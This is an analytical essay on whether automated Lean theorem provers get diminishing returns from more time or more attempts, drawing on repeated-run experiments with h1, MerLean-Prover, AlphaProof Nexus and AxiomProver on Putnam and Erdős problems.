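Two provers could each solve six of twelve problems in the first hour and almost none after that, and so have the same curve of problems solved over time, for different reasons. The first might have six easy problems and six very hard ones, while the second finds all twelve equally hard but stops producing useful new approaches within an hour.

If both provers ran again, the first would solve the same six problems. The second would also solve six, but about three of them would be new, bringing its total to about nine. Restarting is therefore a good use of time only for the second prover.

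Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves a general version of this point for a related curve, which plots an AI agent's chance of completing a task against the time a person needs for it. Tasks with different but constant risks of failure per minute can produce the curve's shape, and so can tasks whose risk rises as they go on. Some analysts had concluded from that shape that the risk declines during a task. Repeated runs of the same tasks help distinguish these cases, because the chance that two runs both succeed depends on how much the tasks differ. In data from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, Zhao found no model with clear evidence of a declining risk, under assumptions that the data cannot verify.

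Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied the effect of more attempts rather than more hours. If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. They confirmed this on 128 mathematics problems that the Pythia language models had attempted many times. But the failure rate averaged over all the problems fell much more slowly, roughly as a power of k.

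Both can be true. Suppose, for example, that the problems' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k attempts is then 1/(k + 1), or 10% after nine attempts and 1% after 99. A problem with a success rate of one half has a 1 in 512 chance of remaining unsolved after nine attempts, so nearly all the remaining failures come from problems with success rates close to zero. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the average failure rate follows a power law if the distribution of success rates follows one near zero and, under mild conditions, only if it does.

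In simulations, estimating the distribution of success rates also predicted the curve's exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the curve. This suggests that, for a theorem prover, several runs on each problem would predict future returns better than one long run on each.

On the Putnam, A5 took the longest for all six Lean provers with usable times, which is evidence that differences between problems cause at least part of the flattening.

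### One long attempt or several

If the solve rate is constant, one three-hour run and three one-hour copies have the same chance of success and use the same computing time on average, as long as all copies stop when one succeeds. One long run is better if the rate rises during a run, because each new copy has to repeat the unproductive early stage, while new copies are better if the rate falls. Comparing one long run with several short ones therefore tests whether the solve rate is constant.

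Moalla and colleagues made this comparison with h1, their simple harness, on research problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that had been open until Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved them. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes two main versions of that system. In the basic version, several copies of a model edit Lean files independently, using Lean's error messages and notes from their earlier rounds. In the full version, the copies share partial proofs, which other models rank by how promising they are, and can send individual gaps in a proof to AlphaProof, DeepMind's specialized prover.

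Moalla and colleagues ran h1 sixteen times on each problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model that Tsoukalas and colleagues used. They calculated the expected results for one, three, six or ten attempts by averaging over every group of that size among the sixteen. A group's cost is the total spent on all its attempts until one produces a proof. The results below are for five problems that h1 and both versions of AlphaProof Nexus solved at least once.

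| Search | Success rate | Average cost of successful searches | Average cost including failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 | $138 |
| h1, three attempts | at least 82.5% | | $202 |
| AlphaProof Nexus basic, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 | not published |
| AlphaProof Nexus full, one attempt | 76% | $317 | not published |

The $317 leaves out the cost of running AlphaProof. The first two rows are the best evidence on whether to run more copies or allow more time, because they differ only in the number of attempts. Reaching the same success rate cost about 46% more with three attempts than with one. If h1's chance of finding a proof per minute had stayed constant during an attempt, the costs would have been equal, so that chance probably rose as an attempt went on, at least up to a point.

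With a larger budget, making more attempts gave a higher success rate. On Erdős problem 152, ten attempts had a success rate of 87.5% at an average cost of $483, higher than the rate for any smaller number of attempts the researchers tested at that cost. Six attempts had a success rate of 94.2% for $535.

Only one set of results for the five problems fits the published success rates for different group sizes: 16, 16, 15, 13 and 6 successes in 16 attempts each. Ten of the fourteen failed attempts were therefore on one problem, almost certainly 152. On the others, one attempt nearly always worked, so running extra copies helped little.

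The advantage of repeating attempts at high budgets may also come from how the runs ended. Moalla and colleagues stopped runs when further spending seemed unreasonable, and some ended because Lean failed. The 82.5% is the success rate of all 80 single attempts when they ended, so it doesn't measure how many of the fourteen failures would have succeeded with more time.

A hypothetical example from the same paper shows when parallel attempts are better than a single one. An attempt has an 80% chance of succeeding after $1, a 10% chance of succeeding after $100, and a 10% chance of failing after $100. One attempt costs $20.80 on average, including failures, and succeeds 90% of the time. Two attempts in parallel cost $9.92 on average and succeed 99% of the time, because when one would need an expensive search, the other usually succeeds quickly and both can stop. In this example, the solve rate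 drops sharply after the first dollar, so a prover that has not succeeded quickly should start again.

On a sixth problem, Erdős 125, all sixteen h1 attempts ended in Lean timeouts. The full AlphaProof Nexus solved it in half of its attempts. Running more copies of h1, or running them for longer, would not have helped without a fix for the cause of the timeouts.

With that problem included, the success rate of AlphaProof Nexus's basic version rose from 36% with one attempt to 82% with ten, while h1's rose only from 69% to 83%. Extra attempts help more when a system is less likely to succeed on a single attempt.

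All six problems come from the nine that the full AlphaProof Nexus had solved, out of 353 attempted. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about problems that a prover may be unable to solve at all.

### MerLean-Prover's repeated runs

Li and colleagues made eight successful runs of MerLean-Prover on each of four graduate-level theorems. These runs provide another test of whether solve rates are constant. The table identifies three of the theorems by their numbers in the paper.

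| Theorem | Average time | Standard deviation | Shortest and longest | Standard deviation ÷ average | Average statements in the plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Banach–Stone | 3.83 h | 0.39 h | 3.27–4.40 h | 0.10 | 16.1 |
| No. 3 | 1.49 h | 0.63 h | 0.86–2.77 h | 0.42 | 7.3 |
| No. 4 | 0.22 h | 0.04 h | 0.17–0.29 h | 0.18 | 2.0 |
| No. 7 | 0.31 h | 0.06 h | 0.25–0.44 h | 0.19 | 2.9 |

If the solve rate were constant, the standard deviation of the solve times would equal their average, and the numbers in the fifth column would be near 1, but they are much smaller. On Banach–Stone, a constant rate with the same average solve time would produce many quick successes, and the chance that all eight runs would take at least 3.27 hours would be about one in 900.

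MerLean-Prover's solve rate on these theorems was therefore close to zero at first and rose later. This is partly because the harness has to prove the statements in its plan one after another, so it cannot finish early by luck. Even if sixteen statements all had the same constant solve rate, the total time would have a standard deviation of only a quarter of its average.

Running eight copies in parallel would have saved little time on Banach–Stone. The fastest of the eight runs took 34 minutes less than the average, and running all eight until it finished would have used 26 machine-hours instead of about four. A three-hour limit would have made all eight runs fail, and restarting then would have repeated the same work without reaching a proof.

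The 17-hour pilot run on Banach–Stone took so long mainly because its plan was 3.6 times the usual length. Its time per statement was about 18 minutes, not far above the usual 15. Li and colleagues suggest that the prover may have chosen a route for which Mathlib had few useful results.

In that case, abandoning the pilot after five hours and starting again would probably have given a proof after about nine hours in total, since none of the eight later runs took more than four and a half hours. Running a second copy from the start would also have guarded against a bad plan. But the team could not have known that five hours was too long until it had repeated the run.

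Li and colleagues selected theorems that MerLean-Prover could already prove. Its solve times might vary much more on a theorem near the limit of its ability.

### How a long attempt can stall

A solve rate can also fall during an attempt. Moalla and colleagues varied how many turns h1 worked before it replaced its history with a summary. Using Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 50 of 100 PutnamBench problems when it summarized after every turn, 72 when it summarized every 10 turns, and 60 when it summarized every 200. Very frequent summaries discard useful context, while very long histories seem to make the model less productive.

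Some long attempts repeat themselves. On one graduate-level algebra problem, Claude Code gained almost nothing from the extra time because it resubmitted an unchanged file 170 times. On the same problem, h1 edited its file after each of 17 failed checks and found a proof.

Tsoukalas and colleagues found a less obvious form of stalling in failed attempts on Erdős problems. Their system often moved the main difficulty into a helper lemma that restated the original problem in slightly different words, and telling it not to do this did not stop it. The rest of the file could look almost finished even though the system had made no real progress.

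Instructions can help with a different fault, giving up. On the six Erdős problems, one h1 attempt with detailed instructions, including instructions to keep going, did better than six attempts with one-line instructions. Each attempt had a $150 limit.

Numina-Lean-Agent solved Putnam problem B4 when it revised a written proof, but not when it repeatedly started over. How a prover uses its earlier work may therefore matter more than how long it runs or how many copies of it run.

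### Biases in the published times

Reported solve times may understate the total work, because teams may report only the run that succeeded. Suppose a prover takes ten hours on average to solve a problem, with a constant solve rate, and the team restarts it every three hours. The total time still averages ten hours, but the successful run averages only about 1.4 hours. AxiomProver's reported 112 minutes for B4, one of its late problems, could be such a case.

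Solve times leave out the time a prover spends on problems it fails to solve, which makes it look faster. Seed-Prover 1.5 spent 36 hours on the eleven problems it solved, or 3.3 hours per solution. It did not solve A5, and how long it tried is unknown. Including that time would raise the figure to 4.1 hours per solution if it spent nine hours on A5, or 8.1 if it spent 53 hours, as long as its longest successful searches on PutnamBench.

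Teams also extend a prover's budget because it has failed, as Logical Intelligence did with Aleph. The largest budgets therefore go to the hardest problems, so a simple comparison of time with success can make extra time look useless even when it raises the chance of success on every problem.

Changes of method have the opposite effect, because the improvement they bring looks like a result of the extra hours. This may apply to Numina-Lean-Agent's proof of A5, Aleph's later runs and AxiomProver's late proofs.

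As Seed-Prover 1.5 divides a difficult problem into more lemmas, it can use more chips in parallel, so an hour late in a run may contain more computation than an hour near the beginning. Plotting results against clock time would then make the returns to computation look better than they are. Pauses have the opposite effect. If AxiomProver was idle on the night after the exam, the days it took to finish overstate its running time.

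These biases do not all point the same way, and the published data are not detailed enough to correct for them.

### The case for steeply diminishing returns

AxiomProver solved four of the six morning problems in at most eight hours and four of the six afternoon problems in at most three. If all twelve were equally difficult, with the same constant solve rate, the best fit would be about 0.2 per hour. At that rate, each of the other four would have had less than a 2% chance of remaining unsolved by noon the next day. Three of them were still unsolved at that point, according to Axiom Math's December post.

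The extra hours were therefore much less productive than the exam hours, unless AxiomProver spent most of them idle. Numina-Lean-Agent's times show a similar drop, and it spent most of its hours on A5 and B6.

Some provers also showed direct signs of getting stuck on particular problems. Numina-Lean-Agent repeatedly failed on the same lemma in A5, and h1 with Opus 4.7 failed in all eleven attempts at Burnside's theorem. If such cases are common, the solve rate on a hard problem falls as the prover runs out of new approaches, and another day of the same work has little value.

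Someone paying for the computation may not care much whether later solutions take longer because the remaining problems are harder or because the prover has become less productive. Even in the example with constant solve rates, each further solution takes many more hours than the last.

### The case against

The drop after the exam shows that the problems weren't equally hard, but it doesn't show that AxiomProver became less productive on any one problem. All four late problems were among the six that students found hardest. Even a prover with a constant solve rate on each problem would have finished most of the easier ones first and then appeared to slow down.

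Experiments with repeated runs give more direct evidence, and they mostly show solve rates rising. None of MerLean-Prover's eight runs proved Banach–Stone in the first three hours, but all eight had done so by 4.4 hours. On the five Erdős problems, h1 got more from extending one attempt than from dividing the same money among three. In both experiments, a later hour could be more useful than an earlier one because the prover had already completed part of the proof.

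A prover can also keep making useful progress for a long time before it finds a proof. One h1 run found an accepted proof of a graduate-level algebra problem after 95 hours of active work. Another solved a 1992 Putnam problem after 1,123 rounds of summarizing its progress and continuing. These are extreme successes selected from many runs, so they do not show how often long runs succeed.

For the Putnam, the evidence leans somewhat against steeply diminishing returns to more time on individual problems. Differences in difficulty can explain why the number of solved problems levels off, and the best data from repeated runs show solve rates rising early in an attempt. But those data come from problems that the provers could solve fairly reliably. Nobody has published repeated runs of AxiomProver on A5, A6, B4 and B6, where a falling solve rate would matter most.
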